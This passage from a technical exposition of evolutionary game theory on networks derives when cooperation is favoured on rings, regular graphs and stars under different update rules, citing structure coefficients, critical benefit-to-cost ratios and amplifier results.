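Ohtsuki and Nowak also study imitation updating, in which a random player keeps its strategy or copies one of its two neighbours, with all three weighted by fitness. Cooperators keep some of their advantage because the fitness of C₂ and D₂ still affects the update. But C₁ and D₁ now also compete with each other, since the updating player's own fitness counts too. The condition on a large ring is 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P, so σ is 5/3 and the critical ratio is 4.

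Another way to combine the rules is to use death-birth updating for a fraction p of the steps and birth-death updating for the rest. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Zukewich and colleagues that the critical ratio on a large ring is 2/p. The edge contests explain this result, because the cooperator loses 2c under both rules but gets an advantage of b from its extra cooperating neighbour only in the death-birth steps, so it needs pb > 2c.

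### Where the factor of two comes from

Grafen, in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, reaches the same conditions by a different method. An inclusive fitness analysis adds up the effects of a single helpful act on everyone's reproduction, weighting each by relatedness. Relatedness here measures how much more likely than average two players are to share a strategy.

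Suppose the players are numbered around the ring and player 5 helps players 4 and 6. Player 4's higher payoff matters only when player 3 or player 5 updates. If player 5 updates, player 4 competes with player 6, who has received the same help, so the help has no effect. If player 3 updates, player 4 competes with player 2, who has received none, so the help gives player 4 an advantage. Half of the help is therefore wasted, but the full cost counts, because player 5 competes with players 3 and 7, whose payoffs its choice does not affect. On a large ring, relatedness falls almost linearly with distance among nearby players, so the remaining gains and losses have equal weight, and cooperation spreads if b/2 > c.

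Under birth-death updating, help makes player 4 more likely to spread its strategy, which is equally likely to replace player 3's or player 5's. Players 3 and 5 are, on average, as related to player 5 as player 4 is, so the gain and the loss cancel, leaving only the cost of helping.

Grafen uses this analysis to dispute the comparison Ohtsuki and colleagues drew between their results and Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping a relative if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is relatedness. By that comparison, a threshold of 2 would suggest that neighbours on a ring have a relatedness of one half. Grafen calculates that it is (N − 5)/(N + 1), which is 0.71 for 20 players and close to 1 on a large ring. The factor of two comes from who competes with whom, and I think the cancellation between players 4 and 6 shows this conclusively.

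### Why the two comparisons agree

In a well-mixed population, a strategy can be more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant but less likely than its rival, or the reverse. This happens because payoffs change as cooperators become more common, and the two comparisons weight the stages differently. On the ring, C₁ has one cooperating neighbour whether the block has three members or three thousand. The block's tendency to grow is the same at every length except the four in the table's outer rows, so the weighting hardly matters on a large ring.

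Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, give the formula for death-birth updating:

ρ_C = 1/N + (δ/4)(σR + S − T − σP) − (δσ/4N)(R − S − T + P).

The middle term puts one strategy's fixation probability above 1/N and the other's below it. The last term moves both probabilities in the same direction, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In a well-mixed population, the corresponding term doesn't shrink.

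For 100 players on a ring, with δ = 0.001 and averaged payoffs as in the earlier well-mixed examples, the formula gives:

| Game | ρ_C | ρ_D |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 0.0102 | 0.0098 |
| Stag hunt, hare worth 2 | 0.0108 | 0.0091 |
| Snowdrift game (b = 11, c = 8) | 0.0116 | 0.0085 |

In all three games, cooperators do better than chance and better than their rivals. The two comparisons can still disagree on a finite ring, but only in games where the strategies are almost evenly matched. In the stag hunt with 100 well-mixed players, both kinds of newcomer do worse than chance if a hare is worth between 1.65 and 3.30. On the ring, both do worse than chance only if a hare is worth between 3.69 and 3.76.

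The order of the limits also matters less on a ring. Jeong and colleagues find that when the population grows first, at a small but fixed δ, a lone cooperator on a very large ring has a chance of taking over only if 3R + S > T + 3P. This is the same condition as when δ shrinks first.

### Slow takeovers and strong selection

Most updates on a ring change nothing, because they happen away from the boundaries between the two strategies. Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, calculate that a neutral newcomer that takes over a ring of N players needs N(N² − 1)/6 updates on average, compared with N(N − 1) in a well-mixed population. For 100 players, that is 166,650 updates instead of 9,900.

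They also study very strong selection, with fitness e^(δ × payoff), where the candidate with the higher payoff almost certainly wins. In the donation game, the edge of a long block still moves in the cooperators' favour if b/c is above 2. But a lone cooperator earns −2c and loses every contest with defectors who earn 0, so it never forms a long block.

A lone defector among cooperators earns 2b and can convert a neighbour, unless it updates first, which happens one time in three. If it converts a neighbour and b/c is below 2, defection then takes over the ring. If b/c is above 2, the transition probabilities that Altrock and colleagues derive imply that the number of defectors stays at two. Each defector copies the other, who earns more than the cooperator on its other side, while the cooperators next to the pair copy the cooperators behind them, who earn more than the defectors. Neither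 strategy can then spread from a single player to the whole ring, although under weak selection the same game on a large ring clearly favours cooperation.

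## Regular networks with more neighbours

On a ring, the cooperators descended from one player always form a single block. If players have three or more neighbours, as on a square grid, the cooperators can spread in several directions and break into separate groups. The number of cooperators then no longer determines how they are arranged, and the calculation that solved the ring fails. Ohtsuki and colleagues turned to an approximation instead. For death-birth updating on a large network where everyone has k neighbours, they found that selection favours cooperation in the donation game if

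b/c > k.

On a square grid, where k = 4, the recipient of help must gain more than four times what the helper gives up. This result suggests that cooperation should be more common where people have fewer neighbours. Experimenters later tested this prediction with human players.

### Where k comes from

Pair approximation tracks p, the share of players who cooperate, and q_C, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. These two determine q_D, the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates, because counting the links between cooperators and defectors from either end must give the same total. The method ignores any pattern larger than a pair, treating a player's neighbours as independent of one another given that player's own strategy.

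Under weak selection, q_C settles much faster than p changes. Without payoffs, p is as likely to rise as to fall, and payoffs add only a bias proportional to δ. But q_C changes even without payoffs, because whenever an individual copies a neighbour, the two end up with the same strategy. We can therefore hold p fixed, find where q_C settles, and then work out whether payoffs raise or lower p.

q_C settles when copying creates links between cooperators as fast as it destroys them. A defector who switches has just copied a cooperating neighbour. It has that one cooperating neighbour for certain, and each of the other k − 1 cooperates with probability q_D, so the switch creates 1 + (k − 1)q_D links between cooperators on average. A cooperator who switches has just copied a defecting neighbour, so the switch destroys (k − 1)q_C such links. Without payoffs the two kinds of switch are equally common,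 and the gains and losses balance when

(k − 1)(q_C − q_D) = 1.

A cooperator therefore has on average one more cooperator among k − 1 of its neighbours than a defector does, whatever the value of p. Together with the count of links, this gives q_C = p + (1 − p)/(k − 1). For example, if k = 4 and a tenth of the players cooperate, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.4 and a defector's neighbour with probability 0.067.

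When a player on this network updates, a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours may compete for its place. Both receive the same help from the updating player. Among its other three neighbours, the cooperator has 1.2 cooperators on average and the defector has 0.2. The cooperator therefore receives b more than the defector on average, but it bears a cost of c for each of its four neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b > 4c. If each player has k neighbours, the cooperator still has one extra cooperating neighbour on average but helps k players, so the condition becomes b > kc.

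The balance equation also shows why the approximation fails on the ring. With k = 2, it gives q_C − q_D = 1, so cooperators would have only cooperating neighbours, leaving no boundary where either strategy could spread.

### σ and the comparison with chance

A critical ratio of k corresponds to

σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

The structure coefficient σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) is 3 for k = 2, 2 for k = 3, 1.67 for k = 4 and 1.22 for k = 10, and it approaches the well-mixed value of 1 as k grows. The formula follows from the contest for a vacant place. When half the population cooperates, each of the two competitors has, on average, (k + 1)/2 neighbours who share its strategy and (k − 1)/2 who do not. The cooperator's payoff is higher if (k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P, which is the σ rule.

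As in a large well-mixed population, beating the rival requires a payoff advantage when half the players cooperate, and beating chance requires one when a third do, although the network changes the payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues derive that, in a large population, a lone cooperator takes over with probability above 1/N if

(k + 1)²R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.

When k is large, the terms in k² dominate and the condition becomes the one-third rule, R + 2S > T + 2P. In the donation game, the full condition simplifies to 3kb > 3k²c, which is again b/c > k.

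In other games the two comparisons can differ. In the earlier stag hunt, with a hare worth h, on a large network with k = 4, stag hunting beats hare hunting if h is below 3.13 but beats chance only if h is below 2.60. Hare hunting beats chance only if h is above 3.65. When h is between 2.60 and 3.65, newcomers of both kinds do worse than chance. This range is narrower than in a large well-mixed population, where it runs from 1.67 to 3.33, but far wider than on the ring.

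These limits are less certain than σ because the comparison with chance here depends on triples of players, which pair approximation only estimates from pairs. Networks with many triangles may therefore have somewhat different limits.

### Finite networks

The rule b/c > k assumes that N is much larger than k. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, removed that assumption for networks so symmetrical that any two players could trade places without changing the pattern of links. The exact threshold is

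(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2),

which corresponds to

σ = ((k + 1)N − 4k)/((k − 1)N).

Setting k = 2 gives the values already derived for the ring, and setting k = N − 1 gives those for the complete network. Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved the same threshold for every regular network, symmetrical or not. If players add up their payoffs, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is

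ρ_C = 1/N + (δ/2N)[b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)],

apart from terms in δ² and higher.

For 100 players, the formulas give these values:

| Neighbours per player (k) | Critical ratio | σ | σ if N were very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.92 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 49 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 49 | 2,401 | 1.0008 | 1.04 |
| 50 | infinite | 1 | 1.04 |
| 60 | −294 | 0.993 | 1.03 |
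| 99 | −99 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The critical ratio becomes infinite when each player has half as many neighbours as there are players in the network (N = 2k). In the formula for ρ_C, b then has a coefficient of zero, so raising the benefit has no effect. In one such network, the players form two groups of k, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group. Whenever a player updates, all the candidates for its place belong to the same group and have the same neighbours. They therefore receive the same help, and the cooperators among them have lower payoffs because of the cost of helping. The smallest case is a ring of four players.

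When k is greater than N/2, the coefficient of b is negative. Helping a neighbour then benefits the helper's competitors more than the helper's own strategy, and selection can favour spite. In a network of 100 players with k = 60, selection favours paying 1 to harm a neighbour if the harm is more than 294. If the network is complete, the harm only needs to be more than 99.

Simulations support these formulas. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million trials for each setting with δ = 0.01 and found that b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient, with a larger gap for 100 players than for 500. The exact thresholds account for this, since with k = 10 they are 12.25 for 100 players and 10.4 for 500. Taylor and colleagues tested much smaller networks, with k = 3 and between 6 and 20 players, where the correction is large. Cooperation needs a ratio above 6 on two linked rings of five players, but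 only above 3.4 on two linked rings of 18. Their formula predicted which ratios made cooperation fix more often than chance, even at a cost of 0.1, where selection is not especially weak.

Chen's result surprisingly covers every regular network, even though pair approximation assumes that there are no triangles, meaning that no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. Many regular networks have many triangles, but the exact formula contains only N and k. The proof uses coalescence times, which a later section explains, and the only local property of the network it needs is the probability that a random walk returns to its starting point after two steps. This probability is 1/k on any regular network, with or without triangles. Wang and colleagues point out that in public goods games, where whole groups share the benefits, the exact threshold does depend on the number of triangles,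 which pair approximation does not account for.

### The same networks under other update rules

Under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperation on a regular network, however large b is. A cooperator and a defector who are neighbours now compete directly to replace each other. As before, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has among its own. But the defector also receives help from the cooperator and gives none in return. Both therefore receive the same help on average, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc.

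Cooperators do slightly worse still in a finite population. In an inclusive fitness analysis by Taylor and colleagues, the total effect of helping is proportional to −b − c(N − 1), which depends on the network only through its size, N. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* gives the corresponding σ, (N − 2)/N, which is the same as in a well-mixed population. A larger benefit, b, makes the effect more negative because a neighbour who has received help is more likely to replace the helper.

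As on the ring, birth-death and death-birth updating give different results because they differ in who competes with whom. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) notes that competitors also play each other under birth-death updating but tend not to under death-birth updating.

Even under birth-death updating, the network affects some outcomes that σ does not capture. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that a lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a large regular network if (k + 1)R + (2k − 1)S > (k + 1)T + (2k − 1)P. With k = 4, stag hunters meet this condition if a hare is worth less than 2.08, compared with 1.67 in a well-mixed population. Clustering helps the first few stag hunters meet one another but does not change which strategy is more likely to take over.

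Under imitation updating, where a player weighs its own success along with that of its neighbours, the critical ratio on a large regular network is k + 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the extra 2 by treating each player as its own neighbour. Each player then has a link to itself, and because both ends of that link count, its number of links rises from k to k + 2. Death-birth updating on this altered network is the same process as imitation on the original one.

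Networks therefore do not always promote cooperation. Cooperators on a regular network have the same share of cooperating neighbours under death-birth and birth-death updating, but in the donation game this clustering favours cooperation only if cooperators compete for places with players they do not also help.

Which update rule is realistic depends on the case. Death-birth updating suits a forest in which a tree dies and the surrounding trees compete to seed the gap, while birth-death updating suits a colony whose growing members push their neighbours out. Death-birth updating is an odd model of people, because those who change their behaviour ignore how well they were doing. The result for imitation shows that cooperation does not depend on this feature. But a person who compares payoffs with only one neighbour at a time follows pairwise comparison, which never favours cooperation here,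 because the two people compared always play each other.

If a population mixes death-birth and birth-death updating, and a fraction p of its steps are death-birth, the argument used for the ring gives a critical b/c ratio of k/p on a large regular network. A population on a square grid that uses death-birth updating half the time therefore needs a ratio above 8. The threshold is lowest, at b/c > k, when every step is death-birth, and it rises steeply as birth-death steps become more common.

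### Starting with several cooperators

Several cooperators may arrive together, or someone who wants cooperation to spread may choose where to introduce it. On a regular network of N players, n initial cooperators take over with probability n/N when payoffs have no effect. Selection favours cooperation if it raises this probability above n/N. Chen proved that if the n cooperators start in random positions, the critical ratio is the same as for one cooperator.

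Deliberate placement does make a difference. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, found the critical ratio for any starting arrangement under death-birth updating. Let L be the number of links between a cooperator and a defector. Let M be the number of two-step paths that start at a cooperator, pass through any neighbour and end at a defector. Their formula is then equivalent to

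(b/c)* = [kn(N − n) − L] / [n(N − n) − L − M/k].

If the denominator is zero or negative, no benefit is large enough. With one cooperator, L = k and M = k(k − 1), and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

L and M are small when the cooperators are close together, and smaller values lower the critical ratio. But the ratio is always above k. L is positive in any mixed arrangement and M is never negative, so together they reduce the denominator by more than 1/k times the amount by which L reduces the numerator. On a regular network, selection can therefore favour cooperation only if b/c > k, whatever the starting arrangement.

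Each arrangement also has its own σ, related to its critical ratio in the usual way. This σ compares the cooperators' chance of taking over from that arrangement with the defectors' chance after everyone has swapped strategies.

The Frucht network, which has 12 players with three neighbours each and no symmetry, shows how much the placement of cooperators can matter. Chen and colleagues used it as an example, and Richter (2019), in *Fixation properties of multiple cooperator configurations on regular graphs*, calculated the range of σ for each number of cooperators. In the table, "far apart" means at least three steps apart.

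| Cooperators at the start | Critical ratio | σ |
|---|---|---|
| One, anywhere | 5 | 1.50 |
| Two, far apart | 5.4 | 1.45 |
| Three, far apart | 6 | 1.40 |
| Two neighbours with no neighbour in common | 4.67 | 1.55 |
| Two neighbours with one neighbour in common | 4.42 | 1.58 |
| Three who are all neighbours of one another | 3.9 | 1.69 |
| Five, in the best arrangement | 3.64 | 1.76 |

Adding distant cooperators raises the threshold, and adding adjacent ones lowers it. The threshold concerns only whether payoffs raise the cooperators' chance of taking over above what it would be if payoffs had no effect. That baseline chance is 1/4 for three cooperators and 1/12 for a lone cooperator, so a higher threshold does not mean that distant cooperators reduce the first one's chance of success.

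On some small networks, whether selection can favour cooperation depends on how cooperators and defectors are initially arranged. In one example from Chen and colleagues, no benefit is enough for a lone cooperator, but a particular group of cooperators has a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of 42. On another network, with nine players and k = 4, a lone cooperator needs a ratio of 28, but no benefit is enough for a particular larger group. Calculating the ratio for one arrangement is quick, but a network of N players has 2^N arrangements, and Chen and colleagues left open whether the best one can be found efficiently.

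Chen and colleagues prove that, under birth-death updating, weak selection lowers cooperators' chance of taking over on every regular network, from any starting arrangement that includes both cooperators and defectors.

Placement also matters less as the network grows. In the formula, n(N − n) increasingly outweighs L and M, so the critical ratio approaches k for every arrangement. For k = 3 and 10,000 players, Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio is within about 0.22 of 3 for any arrangement. A takeover in a large population is long, and copying creates new clusters along the way, so the starting arrangement has little overall effect.

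### All regular networks with up to 14 players

In *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs*, Richter (2019) asked which small networks have the largest σ when the cooperators are in the best places. The survey covers every connected regular network with 6 to 14 players and at least three neighbours per player, except the densest ones, where each size and degree has only one network. About 50 million of the networks have 14 players.

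The maximum σ is largest on networks where each player has three neighbours, and it falls as the number of neighbours rises. The table shows this for ten players, and its last two columns give the values for the best arrangement on the best network.

| Neighbours per player (k) | σ, one cooperator | Critical ratio, one cooperator | σ, best case | Critical ratio, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 6 | 1.88 | 3.3 |
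| 4 | 1.13 | 16 | 1.51 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1.00 | infinite | 1.22 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.92 | −24 | 1.02 | 84 |
| 7 | 0.87 | −14 | 0.91 | −22 |

When each individual has five neighbours, selection cannot favour a lone cooperator however large the benefit b is, but five well-placed cooperators need a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 10. When each has seven neighbours, selection cannot favour cooperators on any network, however they are arranged.

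The best network for k = 3 has two blocks of five players joined by a single link, and the best arrangement fills one block with cooperators. Only one cooperator then has a defecting neighbour, so L = 1 and M = 4, and the formula gives a critical ratio of 3.26. With more neighbours per player, this arrangement is impossible because a block of five is too small to contain all the links its members must have. This explains why the choice of network matters most when players have few neighbours.

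Richter found similar blocks in the best networks of 12 and 14 players with k = 3. Only 4 of the 85 networks with 12 players and 10 of the 509 with 14 players reach the maximum. The cycles in these networks, which are closed routes that visit no player twice, are all short. In the best networks of 12 players, every cycle has between three and seven players. The blocks explain this too, because a cycle cannot cross from one block to the other and back over a single link.

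Richter also argues that the number of cycles of each length predicts a network's maximum σ, with a roughly linear relationship. The evidence for this is weaker than for the finding about blocks, which rests on an exhaustive count. The error measure divides the overall size of the errors by the number of networks rather than by its square root, so the measure shrinks as the number of networks grows, even if the typical error stays the same. The small errors that Richter reports for the larger networks therefore partly result from this measure.

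## The star

A star consists of one central player, the hub, and N − 1 others, the leaves, who are linked only to the hub. A star of 100 players has 99 links, so the players have 1.98 neighbours each on average, almost the same as the 2 on a ring. But under death-birth updating σ is 3 on a large ring and 1 on a star, so the average number of neighbours does not by itself determine how well cooperation does. Tarnita and colleagues proved that σ is 1 on stars of three or more players, for any rate of copying mistakes.

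### Why σ is 1

When a leaf updates, it copies the hub whatever the hub's payoff, because it has no other neighbour. Payoffs therefore matter only when the hub updates and chooses among the leaves. Each leaf plays only with the hub. If the hub cooperates, cooperating and defecting leaves earn R and T respectively. If the hub defects, they earn S and P.

Suppose a share x of the leaves cooperate. A cooperating hub that updates remains a cooperator with probability

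x(1 + δR) / (x(1 + δR) + (1 − x)(1 + δT)) ≈ x + δx(1 − x)(R − T).

For a defecting hub, the chance of becoming a cooperator is about x + δx(1 − x)(S − P). The payoffs enter only through the differences R − T and S − P, so under weak selection

ρ_C − ρ_D = δ[g(R − T) + h(S − P)],

where g and h depend only on the size of the star. Swapping the names of the two strategies must reverse the sign of this expression, as in the proof of the σ rule. The coefficient of P must therefore be minus the coefficient of R, which means g = h. Cooperation has the better chance if R − T + S − P is positive, or

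R + S > T + P.

This is the σ rule with σ = 1. Adding and averaging payoffs give the same result, because each leaf has only one partner and the hub's payoff never affects the outcome.

The size of the star doesn't affect σ either, whereas on a complete network of N players σ is (N − 2)/N. With 20 players and a hare worth 2.4, selection favours stag hunting on a star and hare hunting on a complete network. With a hare worth 3, it favours hare hunting on a star and stag hunting on a ring.

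### The benefit cancels

In the donation game, R − T and S − P both equal −c. A cooperating hub gives b to every leaf and a defecting hub gives b to none, so b does not affect which leaf the hub copies. A cooperating leaf loses c by helping the hub, so its payoff is always c lower than a defecting leaf's. Selection therefore does not favour cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio. It does not favour spite either, because harming the hub gives a leaf no advantage over other leaves. The benefit cancels in the same way on the ring of four players.

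Although selection opposes cooperation on the star, it does so very weakly. The coalescence times that Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, by a method the next section explains, imply that

ρ_C = 1/N − δc(N − 2)/N²,

apart from terms in δ² and higher. For 100 players with c = 1 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.00999, compared with 0.0100 for a neutral newcomer. In a well-mixed population with b = 3, the same game lowers the chance to 0.0095, a reduction about 50 times as large. On the star, only one update in 100 depends on payoffs at all.

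### Starting at the hub or at a leaf

On a star, a newcomer's position affects its chance of taking over far more than its payoff does. Under neutral death-birth updating with N players, a strategy that starts at the hub takes over with probability 1/2. One that starts at a leaf does so with probability 1/(2(N − 1)), which is about 0.005 for 100 players.

This follows from giving the hub a weight of 1/2 and dividing the other 1/2 equally among the leaves. The hub updates once in N steps on average, and each update moves a weight of 1/2 to the strategy of a random leaf. Leaves update N − 1 times as often, but each update moves a weight of only 1/(2(N − 1)) to the hub's strategy. These movements cancel on average, so the expected total weight of the cooperators never changes. The actual total must end at 0 or 1, so the chance that it ends at 1 equals its starting value.

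A newcomer placed at random starts at the hub with probability 1/N and at a leaf with probability (N − 1)/N. Its overall chance is

(1/N) × 1/2 + ((N − 1)/N) × 1/(2(N − 1)) = 1/N,

the usual neutral value. Half of it comes from the single position at the centre.

Under birth-death updating, a strategy is least likely to take over when it starts at the hub. With 100 players, a neutral strategy takes over with a probability of about 0.0001 from the hub and 0.0101 from a leaf. *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes* (de Souza and Neves, 2020) explains that nearly every birth-death step passes a leaf's strategy to the hub, so the hub rarely keeps a strategy long enough to spread it. The paper attributes the reversal under death-birth updating to the fact that nearly every step passes the hub's strategy to a leaf.

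Brewster and colleagues derive exact formulas for stars on which some steps follow one rule and the rest follow the other. When the two rules are equally common, any two neighbours are equally likely to replace each other, so a neutral mutant has a 1/N chance of fixation wherever it starts.

### The star as an amplifier of selection

The star is famous for a result that seems to contradict all this. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005), considered newcomers with a fixed fitness r, whatever the other players do, in a population where everyone else has fitness 1. In a well-mixed population under birth-death updating, such a newcomer takes over with probability

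(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

On a large star, r² replaces r in this formula. A newcomer with a 10 percent advantage is about as likely to take over as one with a 21 percent advantage in a well-mixed population, so its chance rises from about 0.09 to about 0.17. Networks with this effect are called amplifiers of selection. They also make newcomers with a fixed disadvantage less likely to take over.

The square arises because a strategy takes two steps to spread from one leaf to another, first to the hub and then to the other leaf. Fitness affects the chance of being chosen at each step, so the advantage applies twice.

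Under death-birth updating, the star has the opposite effect and is a suppressor of selection. The formulas of de Souza and Neves give the following chances for 100 players and r = 1.1, with well-mixed populations for comparison:

| Update rule | Star, from the hub | Star, from a leaf | Star, random start | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.170 | 0.091 |
| Death-birth | 0.523 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.090 |

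On a large star under death-birth updating, a single mutant placed at a random node has a fixation probability of approximately r/N. With N = 100, a 10 percent fitness advantage therefore raises this probability only from 0.010 to 0.011.

Even under birth-death updating, the amplification depends on where newcomers appear. *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* places them at random. If they arise from copying errors, most appear at the hub, because strategies are replaced most often there. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* reports that the star then fails to amplify selection. For the star in the table, all such newcomers together would have an overall chance of fixation of about 0.004, less than half of 1/N, because 99 percent of them would start at the hub.

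Many other networks behave like the star. *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* found no amplifier under death-birth updating among the random networks it examined, which had up to 14 players. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* later found a class of networks that amplify selection under both birth-death and death-birth updating, at least for advantages of up to 20 percent.

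Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, link the two update rules through the rate at which individuals die of natural causes. In their model, an offspring can displace a neighbour, as in birth-death updating, or neighbours can compete for a place left by a natural death, as in death-birth updating. They find that a large star of N individuals suppresses selection if the natural death rate exceeds 1/√N, taking the ordinary birth rate as 1. This threshold is 0.1 for 100 individuals and 0.01 for 10,000. Large stars in nature would therefore rarely amplify selection, since few organisms live almost indefinitely unless a competitor displaces them.

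### Why amplification does not help cooperation

An amplifier increases an advantage that a strategy already has. Cooperators in the donation game have no fixed advantage because their payoffs depend on their neighbours, and the arrangement of neighbours on a star is unfavourable to them.

A strategy spreads from one leaf to another in two steps, first to the hub and then to the other leaf. Under birth-death updating with averaged payoffs, cooperators are behind at both steps. A cooperating leaf that could convert a defecting hub earns −c, because it helps the hub and gets nothing back. A defecting leaf that could convert a cooperating hub earns b, so cooperators are behind by b + c at the first step. At the second step, they are behind by c, because cooperating and defecting hubs receive the same help from a given set of leaves but only the cooperating hub gives help.

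The cooperators' total disadvantage is b + 2c, compared with c in a large well-mixed population. The star doubles the cost, as it does any small fixed disadvantage, and also makes the benefit count against cooperators. On a large star, σ is therefore 1/3 and the critical ratio is −2. The general birth-death formula of Allen and colleagues gives the same values. Selection then favours harming a neighbour at a cost of 1 if the harm is more than 2.

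Under death-birth updating, the benefit cancels, leaving the cost of cooperating as the only payoff difference. The star suppresses selection under this rule, so it weakens the effect of that cost.

### Joining two stars

Adding a single link between stars can make cooperation possible. Fotouhi and colleagues joined stars in several ways and calculated the critical ratios under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs. The table lists these ratios and the corresponding σ for stars of equal size with many leaves.

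| Network | Critical ratio | σ |
|---|---|---|
| One star | infinite | 1 |
| Two stars, hub to hub | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Two stars, hub to leaf | 3 | 2 |
| Two stars, leaf to leaf | 2.8 | 2.11 |
| Five stars, hubs in a ring | 1.75 | 3.67 |
| Very many stars, hubs in a ring | 1.5 | 5 |

A figure caption in Allen and colleagues gives 3 for the leaf-to-leaf case, but the exact formula in their appendix gives 2.8, which agrees with Fotouhi and colleagues.

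We can derive the value of 2.5 by following a takeover through three stages. With many leaves, a hub rarely copies the other hub, so each star usually becomes uniform before a strategy spreads from one to the other. For each stage, we divide a lone cooperator's chance of completing it among defectors by a lone defector's chance of completing it among cooperators. Under weak selection, this ratio is 1 plus the product of δ and the amount listed for that stage in the table.

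| Stage | Cooperators' advantage |
|---|---|
| Taking over the star where the newcomer appears | −2c |
| Spreading to the other hub | 2(b − c) |
| Spreading from that hub to its leaves | −c |

In the first stage, cooperating leaves earn c less than defecting leaves, as on any single star. A cooperator's chance is the neutral chance multiplied by 1 − δc, and a defector's is the neutral chance multiplied by 1 + δc, so the coefficients of δ differ by 2c.

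In the second stage, one star consists of cooperators and the other of defectors. When the defecting hub updates, it chooses between its own leaves, who earn nothing, and the cooperating hub, who earns almost b − c because nearly all its neighbours cooperate. When the cooperating hub updates, its own leaves earn b − c and the defecting hub earns almost nothing. In both cases, the cooperating candidates earn about b − c more than the defecting ones. This competition between candidates with different neighbours does not occur in a single star.

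In the third stage, the new strategy occupies the second hub but none of its leaves. It has roughly an even chance of taking over that star, though the cost c again slightly favours defection.

The three amounts add up to 2b − 5c, so cooperation has the better chance if b/c is above 5/2. With m stars, the last two stages occur m − 1 times while the first occurs only once, and the critical ratio becomes

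(b/c)* = (3m − 1)/(2m − 2).

Fotouhi and colleagues found this same formula for hubs in a ring, and Allen and colleagues obtained it for hubs that are all linked to one another. The pattern of links between hubs makes no difference here because each hub has so many leaves that its links to other hubs barely affect its average payoff.

The stars do not have to be very large. Two stars with ten leaves each, joined at their hubs, have a critical ratio of 2.67. A difference in size between the stars matters more. If one star has α times as many leaves as the other, the critical ratio for large stars joined at their hubs is (8 + α + 1/α)/4, which is about 4.5 when α is 10.

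Fotouhi and colleagues also connected the hubs of two equal stars through a chain of L intermediaries. The critical ratio is then (10 + 2L)/(L + 3), provided the stars have many more leaves than the chain has players. With one intermediary the ratio is 3, the same as when the hub of one star is joined to a leaf of the other, because that leaf becomes the intermediary. With two it is 2.8, and longer chains lower it towards 2, its value on a large ring.

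Players on a ring of many large stars have about two neighbours on average, as they do on a single star or an ordinary ring, but σ is 5 on the ring of stars, 3 on the ordinary ring and 1 on the single star. Fotouhi and colleagues call networks such as the ring of stars "super-promoters" of cooperation because they are among the few whose critical ratio is below their average number of neighbours.

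### Other changes to the star

Links between leaves also favor cooperation, though less. Allen and colleagues find a critical ratio of 8 for a large star in which each leaf is linked to one other leaf, a pattern called a ceiling fan. These links make leaves differ in the help they receive, so the benefit no longer cancels when the hub chooses among them.

Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, link players to themselves instead. A player with such a link, called a self-loop, sometimes keeps its strategy when it updates. If only the leaves have self-loops, with weight α relative to their link to the hub, the critical ratio on a large star is

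(3α³ + 14α² + 15α + 4)/(2α³ + 8α² + 2α).

It is 20 for α = 0.1 and 3 for α = 1. If only the hub has a self-loop, selection favours spite. Part of the improvement for leaves arises because players in this model, unusually, also play the game with themselves, so a cooperating leaf receives some of its own help. This makes the result weaker evidence that stubbornness alone promotes cooperation.

In Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026), *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, the star stays the same but cooperators may punish defectors. With probability p, a defecting leaf attached to a cooperating hub loses a share B of its payoff. If punishment costs nothing, p is at most one half and the star is large, a lone cooperator beats chance when

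b/c > 3/(pB(1 − A)),

where A is the hub's attitude to risk, from −1 for the most cautious to 1 for the most risk-seeking. With p = 0.5 and B = 0.2, the threshold is 30 for a neutral hub and 15 for the most cautious one. The leaves' attitudes have no effect, because a leaf has only the hub to copy and never compares risky payoffs.

For a neutral hub, this threshold comes from the one-third rule, R + 2S > T + 2P, with the temptation T reduced from b to b(1 − pB). The σ rule with σ = 1 gives a lower threshold, 20 instead of 30, for cooperation to be favored over the rival strategy. On a large star, both comparisons follow the same inequalities as in a large well-mixed population, though selection affects the outcome far less.

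## Irregular networks and measured social networks

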